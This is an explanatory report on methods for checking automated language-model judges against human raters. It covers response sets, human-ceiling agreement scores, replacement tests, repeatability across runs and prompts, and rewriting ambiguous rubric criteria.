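Coverage turns the share of raters who accept an answer into a yes or no, which can give odd results. With a threshold of 60%, a judge's answer about the takeaway would always be right for group A, where both answers reach 60%, and always wrong for group B, where neither does. MSE avoids this by using the shares themselves.

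### What choosing by forced choice cost

Guerdan and colleagues found that judges selected with standard forced-choice validation performed as much as 31% worse than those selected with response sets, though the loss would be smaller for many evaluators.

The preprint gives more detailed results for eight judges. Measures based on the most common answer led to poor choices of judge even when *β* was small. KL divergence did almost as well as MSE until *β* reached about 0.2 to 0.3. An evaluator therefore has less to gain from response sets if few of the raters who say no would also have accepted yes.

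The loss also varied by task. On one of the inference tasks, the judge with the best Cohen's kappa was also the best at estimating prevalence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent, but one version of KL divergence ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo first. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo would have added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimate. In an example from the software's README, forced choice ranked the best judge, o3-mini, fourth.

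The explanation seems to be that judges handle ties differently from one another, so at least some must handle them differently from people. On the fluency task, *β* ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across judges. To test this explanation, Guerdan and colleagues simulated 50 judges and a group of raters. All the measures picked about equally good judges when raters and judges leaned the same way on items where they accepted several answers, but the measures based on the most common answer did badly when they leaned in opposite directions. This supports the explanation, although the simulation uses the same model of raters as the theory.

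### How far to trust the result

The study's main limitation is that it didn't collect response sets from people. The range of *β* came from language models, and people may mark both answers as reasonable more or less often than the models do. If *β* is close to 0 for most human raters, forced choice loses little information about them. Even then, the judges' response sets can differ from their forced choices, and the fluency example shows that this difference alone can lead to a bad choice.

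The simulation also gives every item in a task the same *β*, which is unlikely to be true of real raters. Hardly anyone who calls a thank-you note "not toxic" would also accept "toxic", but many people might accept both for a sarcastic joke. And the simulation assumes that raters who picked the positive option never accept the negative one. For group A, this gives the correct 70% for yes but misses the people who say yes and would also accept no.

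The comparison also favors response sets, because both practical tasks define the correct result by the share of raters who *accept* an answer. That definition suits a filter that should block anything people could reasonably call toxic. But a company that wants to predict which button users will press has good reason to care about forced choices, and the study doesn't show that response sets would help with that prediction.

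The toxicity task used only comments with measured agreement between 0.2 and 0.5. This makes it a good test of difficult cases, but the loss would probably be smaller for ordinary comments, most of which are easy to classify.

These limits affect the size of the loss more than the basic argument. The theorem doesn't depend on the simulation, and it shows that a forced choice can hide a difference the evaluator cares about.

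### What to do in practice

Guerdan and colleagues make four recommendations, and which one applies depends on what ratings the evaluator has or can collect.

A researcher who is still designing the task should specify it fully, for example by adding a "maybe" option with a clear definition. In the simulation with 50 judges, one rating per item on a fully specified task worked as well for choosing a judge as three ratings per item on an underspecified one, so a short definition could save a lot of rating time.

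The definition is important because without it, a rater might choose "maybe" because both answers are reasonable, because she can't decide, because the takeaway is partly memorable, or because she didn't understand the takeaway. The evaluator can recover response sets only if "maybe" means that both answers are reasonable. The toxicity ratings in Civil Comments have a related problem, since one option combines "no" with "unsure".

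Comparisons between two outputs need the same care with ties. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) had six people compare 120 pairs of answers, with ties allowed. Its analysis excluded one rater who agreed less with the others. In 63% of the pairs on which the remaining five disagreed, the disagreement was between a tie and a clear preference. When two raters both picked a side, they agreed well, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.68. Much of the disagreement was therefore about when to call a tie. The instructions could address this by defining a tie, either as two equally good answers or as two answers that would each be better for a different reader.

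Full specification becomes impractical as the number of options grows. A scale from 1 to 5 has 31 possible response sets, which is too many for raters to choose from comfortably. In such cases, Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking raters to mark every option they find reasonable and comparing judges with MSE.

The wording of this request matters too. In the study, the toxicity prompt asked for all the options that "could reasonably apply", while the prompts for summaries also mentioned "different plausible interpretations of the rating criteria". The longer wording seems better for a criterion such as "easy to remember", because it tells the rater to consider readings she might not prefer. She could take the shorter wording to mean only the options she finds hard to choose between.

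An evaluator who already has a large set of forced choices can keep them. She can have people rate about 100 of the items in both formats, use these ratings to estimate the translation between the formats, and apply it to the rest. In the experiment, this worked almost as well as knowing the translation exactly. The number of paired ratings per task is given as 100 in the preprint's main text and 200 in its appendix, but both are small compared with most datasets.

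Suppose that 45 of 100 people in the subset say no, and 15 of those 45 also accept yes. The estimate of *β* is 1/3, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.20 to 0.47. For an item where 55% of raters said yes, this interval implies that between 64% and 76% accept yes, which is above a threshold of 60%. For an item where 40% said yes, the range is 52% to 68%, so the evaluator can't tell whether it passes. She could collect response sets only for items like this one. This calculation also assumes that *β* is the same for every item, so the subset should include both easy and difficult items to check whether *β* is roughly constant.

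If she can't collect new ratings, she should at least compare the full split of forced choices, not just the most common answer. It is less clear which measure she should use. The preprint's main text recommends KL divergence from the human split to the judge's, but a caption in its appendix reports that the opposite direction worked better. The README recommends Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure that is the same in both directions.

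Jensen–Shannon divergence seems safer, because KL divergence from people to the judge becomes infinite if the judge never gives an answer that some people gave. This can easily happen when the judge rates each item only ten times. She can also try several values of *β* and see whether the same judge ranks first each time. If it does, the missing response sets probably don't matter for her choice of judge.

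### What response sets cost

Asking a model judge for response sets takes no more calls than asking for single answers, although asking for both doubles the number. The effort for human raters is less certain. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that when the options are just yes and no, a response set may be easier to give than a forced choice because the rater doesn't have to break a tie. With many options, though, the rater has to consider each one separately. Guerdan and colleagues didn't time any raters, so an evaluator should run a small pilot to compare how long each format takes.

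Raters can tick every reasonable answer and then star the best one. This saves effort by collecting both kinds of rating at once, though ticking several answers first could influence which one they star.

The method works only for a limited number of separate options, not for scores such as 73 out of 100. Even a five-point scale caused problems in the experiment, because raters can mark 31 different sets of ratings as reasonable, and the summary datasets had only eight ratings per item, too few to estimate how common each set was. The researchers therefore counted ratings of 4 and 5 as positive and the rest as negative, which made the estimates more stable but removed the difference between a 1 and a 3. Raters could instead give the lowest and highest ratings they find reasonable. On a five-point scale, that leaves only 15 possible answers and still shows how wide each rater's range is.

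A more serious worry is that raters will tick everything. According to the README, forcing them to choose only hides their uncertainty. That is a fair answer for raters who find several options reasonable, but someone in a hurry can also tick every box. If people who always accept both answers replace a fifth of the raters in group B, the share who accept yes rises from 55% to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 64%, and the takeaway passes the 60% threshold. If the same people had to choose one answer and did so at random, the yes vote would fall only to 54%.

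According to the README, even hurried, noisy response sets are good enough to rank judges. The evidence is a simulation in which the raters' mistakes were unrelated to the differences between judges. But if raters tick too many boxes, their mistakes would favor a judge that also accepts too much.

An evaluator can catch such raters by including some items with only one defensible answer, such as a takeaway that breaks off after three words, which nobody could reasonably call easy to remember. A rater who repeatedly accepts both answers for these items isn't following the instructions. The evaluator can also ask raters to briefly explain each answer they ticked on a few items. A careful rater who accepts both answers for the budget sentence should be able to explain that it is simple but has no hook.

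## Checking an automated judge against people and against itself

An evaluator can use human ratings to test a judge model before letting it score thousands of outputs alone. She needs to check both whether the judge agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other and whether it gives the same verdict when asked again, because a judge can pass either test and fail the other.

### Why one agreement figure misleads

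The usual check compares the judge's scores with gold labels, such as the median of several human ratings, and reports one figure for the whole benchmark. That figure combines results from items that everyone agrees on and items that people disagree on.

Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, found that automated judges matched people more accurately when people agreed with one another. Their dataset, UPHELD, contains conversations by professional script writers. Language models wrote alternatives to the writers' turns, and five people rated how similar each alternative was to the original in content and style, and whether it was a reasonable thing to say next. All five gave the same answer on about a quarter of the items. A yes-or-no judge matched the most common human answer with an accuracy of 0.93 on those items, 0.80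 where three or four people agreed, and 0.755 where two did. For a judge that used a five-point scale, the figures were 0.63, 0.38 and 0.34. The same judge would therefore look better on a benchmark with more items that people agree on.

Subasic and colleagues treat human disagreement as a measure of an item's difficulty. But where only two of the five raters gave the winning answer, a judge marked wrong may have agreed with one of the other three. The yes-or-no judge also had an easier task than the people did. At least three of any five yes-or-no answers must match, so the most divided items must come from the scales with more options.

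### Giving a person the judge's task

A judge's agreement of 0.63 means little until the evaluator knows how well a person would have done. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) propose a way to find out, called Consensus-Sensitive Judge Evaluation. They tested it on ratings of code summaries, code readability, and commit messages, which are programmers' notes describing a change. The criteria included subjective ones such as conciseness and fluency.

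The method first groups the items by how closely the human raters agreed. Within each group, it measures the judge's agreement with the median human rating. It then holds out each human rater in turn and measures that person's agreement with the median of the others.

The last step is necessary because a median is easier to agree with than one person's rating. Some raters are strict, some are lenient and all of them make occasional mistakes, but these differences partly cancel out in a median of six. A judge can therefore agree with the median more closely than two people agree with each other, even if it is no better at rating than either of them.

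The table shows Krippendorff's alpha for GPT-4 on 400 commit messages. Six people had rated how well each message explained the reason for a change.

| How far apart the human ratings were | Share of messages | GPT-4 and the median | People and each other | One person and the median of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All messages | 100% | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Identical | 21% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
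| One point | 29% | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Two points or more | 50% | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

On the most disputed half of the messages, GPT-4 reaches 0.63 and a person given the same easy target reaches 0.57, a difference that is not statistically significant. GPT-4's lead looks much larger against the 0.40 that people reach without that target.

Choosing items because people disagreed on them also favors the judge. Suppose a summary counts as disputed because one rater gave it a 2 and another gave it a 5. A judge that gives it a 3 or a 4 is only half a point from their midpoint, while each rater is 1.5 points from it, even if the judge is no better at rating summaries than they are.

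He and colleagues tested this by putting a person in the judge's place. On disputed code summaries, GPT-4-turbo beat the human baseline by 0.43 for both Java and Python when rating whether a summary covered what the code does. They then held out one human rater to act as the judge and used the disagreement between the other two to pick the disputed items. The human judge led by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python, while GPT-4-turbo, scored the same way, led by only 0.26 and 0.30.

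Comparing a judge with human raters only on unanimous items is biased against the judge, because every rater scores a perfect 1.00 by definition. When five raters selected the unanimous commit messages and the sixth was tested, human agreement on explaining the reason fell to 0.76. GPT-4 was still significantly worse. But in a similar check on code readability, the shortfall of another judge, Mistral Large, fell from 0.27 to 0.13 and was no longer significant. It is fairer to use some raters to sort the items and others for the comparison, such as three for each when there are six raters per item.

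Across all items, the best judge from each original study scored below the human baseline on every criterion, by 0.03 to 0.30. Newer models did not reliably close the gap. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each beat the older judge in at most four of nine comparisons, so a stronger model is evidently not automatically a better judge. However, He and colleagues reused the prompts that had worked best for the older judges, which may have lowered the newer models' scores.

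### Human-Ceiling Agreement

A separate result for each level of agreement makes it hard to rank several judges, so He and colleagues also propose a single score, *Human-Ceiling Agreement* (HCA). It uses three average distances for each item *i*:

- *C*ᵢ is the distance between two human ratings.
- *D*ᵢ is the distance between the judge's rating and a human rating.
- *R*ᵢ is the distance between a random rating and a human rating, where the random ratings follow the overall proportions in which people used the scale.

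Each item has a weight *w*ᵢ = max(0, *R*ᵢ − *C*ᵢ), which is large when people agree much more closely than chance would produce. The score is

HCA = Σ *w*ᵢ(*R*ᵢ − *D*ᵢ) / Σ *w*ᵢ(*R*ᵢ − *C*ᵢ)

A judge scores 0 if its ratings are no closer to people's ratings than random ones are, and 1 if they are as close as people's ratings are to each other. He et al. illustrate this with three items on a five-point scale, assuming that people use all five points equally often.

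| Human ratings | *C* | *R* | Weight | Judge's rating | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 4, 4, 3 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 4 | 0.33 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 2.67 | 1.73 | 0 | Any | Irrelevant |

The score is (2 × 1 + 0.67 × 1) / (2 × 2 + 0.67 × 0.67) = 0.60, so the judge is 60% of the way from random to human.

On the real data, GPT-4 scored 0.87 for judging how well commit messages explained the reason for a change and 0.75 for how well they described the change itself. Scores for judging conciseness were much lower. On Java summaries, GPT-4-turbo scored 0.29 and all three newer models scored below zero, which is worse than random. On Python summaries, the newer models scored between 0.21 and 0.33. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a judge of conciseness they have checked on one kind of text will work on another.

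The third item in the example shows the main drawback of HCA for subjective criteria. People gave it a 1, a 3 and a 5, so it has no weight, and the judge's rating of it doesn't affect the score. If readers of a finance blog disagree about a takeaway because they interpret "easy to remember" differently, that takeaway will count for little in HCA. In the commit data, the most disputed half of the messages carried only 17% of the weight. HCA mostly measures how a judge performs where people agree, so the disputed items need a separate report, as He and colleagues recommend.

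A judge can score above 1 without being better than people. Suppose three people rate an item 3, 4 and 5, and the judge rates it 4. The people are 1.33 points apart on average, but the judge is only 0.67 from them because it chose the middle rating. With the same random ratings as before, HCA for this item alone would be 4.33. One judging system scored 1.13 on code readability, but the human ratings for that task were only slightly closer to each other than to random ones.

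### What it takes to replace a human rater

The 2025 alternative annotator test, or Alt-Test, was designed to help teams decide whether to use a judge instead of another human rater. It holds out each human rater in turn and checks whether the judge agrees with the remaining raters about as well as the held-out person does, allowing for a small margin. The test requires the same people to rate every item, which is rare in large projects.

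Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, remove this requirement. Their version works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of items, allowing repeats, that is as large as the original set.
2. Draw three human ratings for each item and calculate Krippendorff's alpha.
3. Replace one of the three ratings with the judge's and calculate alpha again.
4. Repeat these steps several hundred times.

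The judge may lower alpha by up to 10% of the human disagreement, or 0.1 × (1 − *α*), where *α* is the agreement of the all-human panel. If *α* is 0.60, the allowed loss is 0.04. The judge passes if the loss stays within the limit in at least about 95% of the repetitions. This is a *non-inferiority test*, which checks only that the replacement is not much worse.

"Can replace a human rater" therefore means that replacing one person in a panel of three with the judge would not make the panel noticeably less consistent. Passing this test doesn't justify replacing all three people, because the test keeps two of them. If the human raters share a mistake, a judge that makes the same mistake will pass.

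Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 35%. No model passed on a dataset about persuasiveness, and all passed on one of restaurant reviews. The task mattered more than the choice of judge, so a team has to run the test on its own criterion. About 100 items were usually enough for the test.

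One dataset of small images has known correct labels, which allowed a direct check of the test. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works when there is a correct answer, but it can't show what passing means on tasks without one.

### How a random judge can pass

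The allowed loss grows as people disagree more, which is meant to make the test fair to judges of subjective criteria. But when people hardly agree at all, the test can pass a judge that answers at random. In simulations, this happened only when human agreement was below 0.1.

If a random judge replaces one person on a panel of three, the panel's alpha falls to about a third of its former value. Only one of the three pairs of raters still consists of two people, and the other two pairs agree no better than chance, which counts as zero on alpha's scale.

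| Human agreement | Agreement after the swap | Loss | Allowed loss | Random judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.04 | Fails |
| 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.08 | Fails |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.095 | Can pass |

The loss and the allowance are equal when human agreement is about 0.13. The simulated judge needed slightly lower agreement than that, probably because it also has to stay within the allowance in nearly every repetition. When people agree this little, there is almost no agreement for a random judge to reduce.

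Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. Agreement on subjective criteria is often close to that limit. It was barely above 0.2 among Kraus and Kroll's workplace raters, and below 0.15 for several datasets of preferences between AI outputs in Omar and colleagues' own study. When agreement is this low, an evaluator should first clarify the criterion or collect ratings for each reading separately.

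Even with higher agreement, the test favors the majority. In another simulation, raters came from a large group and a small group with different views. A judge that followed the large group usually passed, while one that followed the small group rarely did when the large group dominated the pool. If most raters think "easy to remember" means simple language, a judge with that reading can pass the test even if it rejects every mnemonic that uses a hard word.

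Omar and colleagues offer two remedies. The first is to run the test separately within each group. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when all raters were pooled, but only Gemma-3-12B passed in each of 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx raters. The second remedy is to fail a judge that raises agreement too much, because such a judge hides variation among people. This requirement makes sense only when the disagreement comes from valid readings rather than carelessness.

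All these measures compare single answers, so they share the weakness of forced choice that Guerdan and colleagues found when they tested judges with response sets.

### Showing the judge what people said

If a judge disagrees with people because it applies a different reading, showing it some human ratings may help. Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) tried this in *PrivacyAlign* with AI agents that send messages on a user's behalf. People read two possible messages for each scenario, marked whether each one leaked sensitive information or omitted something the task needed, and explained their answers. Both criteria are subjective, since people differ over what is private and which details matter.

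Four judge models then scored new messages for the same scenarios. When their prompts included no human annotations, the average Cohen's kappa between two judges was 0.47 for leaks and 0.25 for omissions. When the prompts included people's ratings and explanations of the two original messages, kappa rose to 0.71 and 0.44, and agreement increased for every pair of judges.

This alone doesn't show that the judges became more accurate. Judges that read the same annotations will tend to give the same answers, even if the annotations are wrong. Tamber and colleagues therefore also compared the judges with their own careful labels for 60 messages. Without annotations, the average kappa was 0.45 for leaks and 0.29 for omissions. These averages rose to 0.54 and 0.37 when the judges saw annotations for the other message in the same scenario. They rose further, to 0.59 and 0.47, when the judges also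 saw annotations for the message they were judging, but those annotations partly give away the answer.

The middle condition is closer to real use, where the judge scores outputs that nobody has rated. In that condition, the judges nearly matched the paid raters' majority vote on omissions, where the vote had a kappa of 0.39, but still did worse than the vote on leaks, where it had a kappa of 0.62. The evidence is thin because it rests on 60 messages and the researchers' own labels, and two of the four judges got slightly worse on omissions. Still, the method takes little effort to try. An evaluator could have readers rate two finance posts and explain their ratings, add these to the judge's prompt, and test the judge on posts the readers rated separately.

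### Showing people what the judge said

The reverse procedure can make a judge look better than it is. In *DyMT-ESB*, a study of social bias in conversations with language models, Hida, Kaneko and colleagues (2026) had three of the paper's authors independently label 125 model responses as biased or not. Their majority label matched the judge's 79% of the time. The raters then reviewed the responses where they had disagreed with the judge, saw its label and reason, and said whether the label was acceptable. Agreement rose to 97%, and Cohen's kappa from 0.31 to 0.91.

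In a sample of 125, the number of mismatches fell from about 26 to about 4. But the second round could only increase agreement with the judge, because raters didn't reconsider the responses on which they already agreed with it. The question had also changed, and a rater who would call a response unbiased may still find "biased" an acceptable label, much as a rater can accept two answers in a response set. Hida and colleagues warn against treating the second figure as independent agreement.

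The raters may have shifted because they recognized that the judge had a legitimate reading, or because they deferred to a fluent explanation. To tell which happened, an evaluator could include responses on which the raters and the judge agreed, and show some of them with the opposite label and an equally fluent reason. If raters often accept the opposite label on these clear cases, their approval of the judge is weak evidence that its reading was legitimate.

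For the main measurement, people should commit to their ratings before they see anything from a model. Tamber and colleagues showed annotators an AI-written comparison of the two messages, but only after the annotators had submitted their first answers. The comparison listed what each message contained without judging it, and annotators could then correct oversights, such as a missed detail. Evaluators who use this method should keep both sets of answers to see how many changed and in which direction.

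### Whether the judge repeats itself

Even a judge that matches people on average may give the same output different verdicts on different runs. Shergadwala tested for this using the performance reviews and career statements from the two human-resources tools. Four models each wrote outputs for 80 fictional workers, 320 in all. Each of the four models then judged every output 90 times, producing 115,200 judgments. Shergadwala set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choice, to 0.

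Verdicts rarely changed across runs, with average agreement of at least 99.3% for objective criteria and about 99.99% for subjective ones. Most exceptions involved small models, for which agreement fell to 88.6% on a question that combined several requirements. This is another reason to split criteria before scoring.

The judges' stated reasons varied much more than their verdicts. Software reduced each reason to its main number, quotation or claim and grouped similar ones. The score for a criterion was the share of runs in the largest group. Scores for subjective criteria ranged from 35% for whether a career statement felt action-oriented to 83% for whether its headline was a punchy slogan. The word limit on performance reviews scored only 19%, because the judges kept reporting different word counts. Shergadwala calls this combination of steady verdicts and unsteady reasons a "stability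 trap", because an auditor who looks only at the verdicts will not notice that the reasons vary.

The warning is justified for word counts. If a judge counts 185 words in an output on one run and 192 on another, at least one count is wrong, even though both are under the limit of 200. The verdict may still be correct, but the judge isn't reliable enough to check an output of 199 words.

Citing different evidence in different runs is a less convincing sign that a judge is unreliable when the criterion is subjective. A judge might cite "transform" in one run and "lead" in another as signs that a statement is action-oriented, and both can be good evidence for the same verdict. A person who rated the statement twice might also mention a different word each time, and we wouldn't call her unreliable for that.

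The grouping method may also exaggerate how much the reasons differ. Shergadwala chose a strict similarity threshold so that the software could tell "155" from "156", and used the same threshold for prose. Two paraphrases of one reason could easily fall into different groups. Without a sample of reasons that people had grouped by meaning, it isn't clear how much of the variation is only in wording. Shergadwala stresses in the abstract that reasons for subjective verdicts varied widely, but calls them robust in the closing section, even though half of the 14 subjective criteria scored below 55%.

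Shergadwala also suggests that judges invent evidence afterwards to support a verdict, but the experiment doesn't establish this. The required format normally made the judge write its reason before its verdict. The judge may have been set to answer "yes" from the start, but variation in its reasons can't prove that.

### What 99% agreement leaves open

The near-perfect verdict agreement needs as much caution as the varying reasons, because the study had no human labels and so can't show whether any of the verdicts were right. Shergadwala acknowledges this and argues that stability is still a precondition for automated checking. Reproducible verdicts do require stability, but stability doesn't show that they are correct, since a program that always printed "yes" would also agree with itself 100% of the time.

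The judges also saw few outputs likely to make their verdicts vary, because the outputs came from models that had received the instructions, and Shergadwala did not add any that deliberately broke them. If almost every career statement was clearly motivational, agreement on "motivational tone" is weak evidence of how the judges would treat a borderline one.

Temperature 0 also makes a judge more likely to give the same answer across runs, because the model picks the most likely next word at every step. It doesn't guarantee identical answers, and Shergadwala cites earlier work in which accuracy varied by up to 15% across runs with settings meant to remove randomness. Temperature 0 also hides how close a decision was, since a judge that would say "yes" 55% of the time at a higher temperature may say it every time at 0. An evaluator should test at the temperature she plans to use, and repeat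 the test at a higher one if she wants to find borderline cases.

People are less consistent than this, including the procurement experts in Rair and colleagues' study. But repeating nearly all of its verdicts doesn't make a judge a better rater. If people split 55 to 45 over whether a takeaway is easy to remember, a judge that passes it in all 90 runs gives only one side's answer. More runs give no information about the other side, so they can't replace additional raters.

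Different reasons are a problem when they reflect different readings of the instruction. If a judge passes one takeaway because it rhymes and the next because its words are simple, its pass rate doesn't measure either quality. The evaluator can sort a sample of the judge's reasons by reading, which is more informative than comparing their wording. She can also rerun the judge on outputs that pass under one reading but fail under another, such as the budget sentence and the "three Ds" mnemonic. If the judge keeps passing the first and failing the second, it is probably applying the simple-language reading, whatever reasons it gives.

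### Changing the prompt

An automated judge can give the same verdict every time with one prompt, yet give a different verdict when the evaluator rewords the prompt. Shergadwala did not test different prompts, but results from the other studies suggest that the choice of prompt matters.

In UPHELD, asking a yes-or-no judge to explain its answer lowered its correlation with human ratings from 0.40 to 0.23 for content and from 0.35 to 0.15 for style. With a five-point scale, the same request made little difference, moving the correlation from 0.26 to 0.28 for content and from 0.24 to 0.20 for style. Asking for reasons makes a judge easier to inspect, but it can also change the judge's verdicts.

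Omar and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro passed their replacement test on 60% of datasets when prompted to reason step by step and on 80% when the prompt included a few worked examples. GPT-5.6 Luna passed on 29% with either prompt, but on 53% with a majority vote over three kinds of prompt. No single prompt was best for every model. When each judge used its best prompt for each dataset, the overall pass rate rose from 35% to 47%.

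Part of that rise could be luck, since the best of several prompts may have scored well by chance. The evaluator should choose the prompt using one set of human-rated outputs and test the judge on another.

To check a judge for her own criterion, she could run it on 100 human-rated outputs, including clear failures and borderline cases. She could write three or four prompts that mean the same thing and run the judge several times with each. One prompt might ask whether the takeaway is "easy to remember" and another whether readers "will find it easy to recall". She can also reverse the order of the answer options. When the judge compares two outputs, she should swap their positions, as Tamber and colleagues did, because judges may favor the first or second output.

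An evaluator can count how often an automated judge's verdict on the same output changes between runs of the same prompt and how often it changes between prompts. If most changes occur between runs, averaging several runs will help. If most occur between prompts, repeating one prompt will make the verdict look more reliable without removing that prompt's bias. If the changes occur mostly on outputs that human raters also disagreed about, the criterion probably needs revising.

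## Rewriting criteria that raters or judges read differently

If raters' reasons show that they read a criterion differently, the evaluator can rewrite it. Suppose the finance blog's author has decided that "easy to remember" means simple language. The evaluator then has five ways to fix the question "Is each takeaway easy for readers to remember?"

| Repair | New wording in the rubric | Case it settles |
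|---|---|---|
| Define the term | "Easy to remember" means that the takeaway gives its advice in everyday words. | The budget sentence passes without a mnemonic. |
| Add examples | Passes: "Use a budget to track your expenses." Fails: "Utilize a budget to monitor your expenditures." | Both have seven words, so "simple" can't mean "short". |
| Split a compound criterion | Ask separately whether each takeaway gives actionable advice. | "Money matters" is simple but advises nothing. |
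| State the scope | Score only the three takeaways in the conclusion, one at a time. | A difficult introduction doesn't count against the post. |
| Decide borderline cases | A financial term passes only if the post has explained it. | "Diversify your investments" depends on the rest of the post. |

Splitting is the easiest of these to misuse. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an atomic criterion as a minimal yes-or-no proposition, about "whether" and never "how much". A request for takeaways that are actionable and easy to remember contains two such propositions, and the takeaways must satisfy both. But simple language and a mnemonic are alternative readings of "easy to remember". If the evaluator made each a separate criterion and required both, the budget sentence and the "three Ds" mnemonic would both fail, although each satisfies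 a fair reading.

*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed list of seven repairs for rubrics that model judges apply. One replaces an abstract phrase with something a judge can observe, so "shows good reasoning ability" becomes a requirement to identify assumptions, derive intermediate steps and draw conclusions that follow. Another caps the score, for example at 2 out of 5 if a response contains any false claim. Others list things that should earn no credit, such as headings that add no content or technical terms that the response never applies. A rewritten criterion can have at most 150 words and two of these no-credit clauses, which stops the rubric from growing every time someone finds a new loophole.

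To fix the scope problem, they tell the judge to give a score of 0 if the prompt didn't ask for code, and otherwise to score the code. This is harmless when the judge compares two responses to the same prompt, because both get 0. But in an average over many prompts, it would penalize a model for leaving out code nobody requested. Harness-IF's "not applicable" verdict is better for such averages.

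### What the new wording gains and excludes

With the new rubric, raters answer the same question about the budget sentence, and they have a rule for "Diversify your investments". They may still disagree about whether "expenses" is an everyday word, but that is a much smaller disagreement.

Under the new criterion, "Mind the three Ds: duration, drawdown and diversification" now fails unless the post explains all three terms. This excludes the mnemonic reading, which is also legitimate. The criterion also passes plain sentences that nobody will recall. The evaluator should therefore report the result as "uses simple language", because readers will assume that a high memorability score means someone tested memory.

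The evaluator should put the new wording in the model's prompt as well. Otherwise, a model that writes a good mnemonic loses a point unfairly.

*SCICONVBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of how well models clarify scientific problems in conversation, offers a simple way to test a rewritten criterion. Before the main scoring, an annotator scored five cases whose expected scores the benchmark's authors had already agreed on. Where the annotator's scores differed, the authors reworded the rubric and kept the expected scores. This makes sense when the authors are entitled to say what a criterion means, because the expected scores then reflect their intended meaning, and a mismatch shows that the wording didn't convey it.

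The annotator later flagged five of the 80 cases in the main set as ambiguous even under the revised rubric, and the authors kept them in the data with best-effort scores. With only one annotator, the procedure can't show that two experts would read the new wording the same way. An evaluator should test a rewritten criterion with raters who didn't help write it, using outputs other than the ones that led to the rewrite.

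### Which criteria draw the most disagreement

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, compared the verdicts of two model judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on reports from three AI research systems. Both judges checked 931 yes-or-no criteria for each system, and they disagreed on 21.5% of the 2,793 pairs of verdicts. The disagreement rate was 27.9% for criteria that called for critical analysis, such as an assessment of a method's limitations, and about 14% to 15% for criteria about depth or listing items. Criteria with a quantitative threshold had the highest rate, 36.7%, but that figure comes from only ten criteria.

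These are disagreements between two models, with no human verdicts to show which was right. Keywords determined the categories, and a criterion could belong to several. Rao and Callison-Burch caution that the analysis doesn't establish that rewriting the criteria would make the judges more reliable. A better definition also may not fix most of the disagreements, because in 75% of them Gemini passed the report and Sonnet failed it. If the judges had only understood the words differently, we would expect a more even split. The pattern looks more like a difference in strictness, and the natural fix for that is a clearer line between pass and fail.

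Another test in the same paper compared Gemini 3 Flash with human graders on chemistry exams. One criterion gave credit for partially explaining how potential energy relates to ionization energy. On that criterion, Gemini matched the grader on only 5 of 32 answers, and Cohen's kappa was −0.385, below the 0 expected by chance. Gemini gave credit for partial explanations where the grader did not.

The graders apparently gave credit for a partial explanation only to students who had missed the two points that another criterion gave for a full one. The evidence is that the highest exam score any student received equals the total for every criterion except the partial one. The judge scored each criterion in a separate call, and a full explanation contains a partial one, so "yes" was a natural answer to the partial criterion even when the explanation was full. Adding "Give this credit only if the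 answer does not earn credit for a full explanation" to the criterion would probably fix this. Splitting a rubric can therefore create ambiguity as well as remove it, because a criterion may depend on another that the judge no longer sees.

### Rewriting the clauses that judges dispute

Disagreement among judges is easy to measure, and in October 2026 Han and Kim tested whether an evaluator could use it to repair a rubric without collecting human ratings. They used five judges from three companies: Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The rubrics came from three datasets that already had human ratings. SummEval has news summaries that experts scored for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. HealthBench has physicians' verdicts on medical conversations, and USR has ratings of chat responses for qualities such as being engaging or natural.

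The procedure had four steps:

1. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, split the rubrics for SummEval and USR into smaller clauses. With HealthBench's 34 existing criteria, this made 75 clauses.
2. Each judge gave a verdict and a short reason for every clause on a fifth of the data.
3. For each clause, the researchers counted how often pairs of judges gave different verdicts. They selected the most disputed clauses in each rubric, up to five and never more than half.
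4. The editor rewrote each selected clause once, after seeing the outputs that divided the judges and the judges' reasons. It also attached examples of a pass and a fail if all five judges had agreed on some.

This produced 23 rewritten clauses. As a control, the editor rewrote 23 clauses drawn at random from those it had not selected, using the same prompt and rule for adding examples. Without this control, a rise in agreement could have come from the extra detail that any rewrite adds. The judges then scored the remaining data under each version of the rubric.

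Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses and tests in advance. They would count a change in Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement, as an effect only if the change was at least 0.05 and its 95% confidence interval excluded zero.

| Dataset | Change in alpha among judges | Alpha compared with the control | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 | +0.074 | −0.007 |
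| HealthBench | −0.012 | +0.003 | −0.023 |
| USR | +0.027 | +0.007 | +0.005 |

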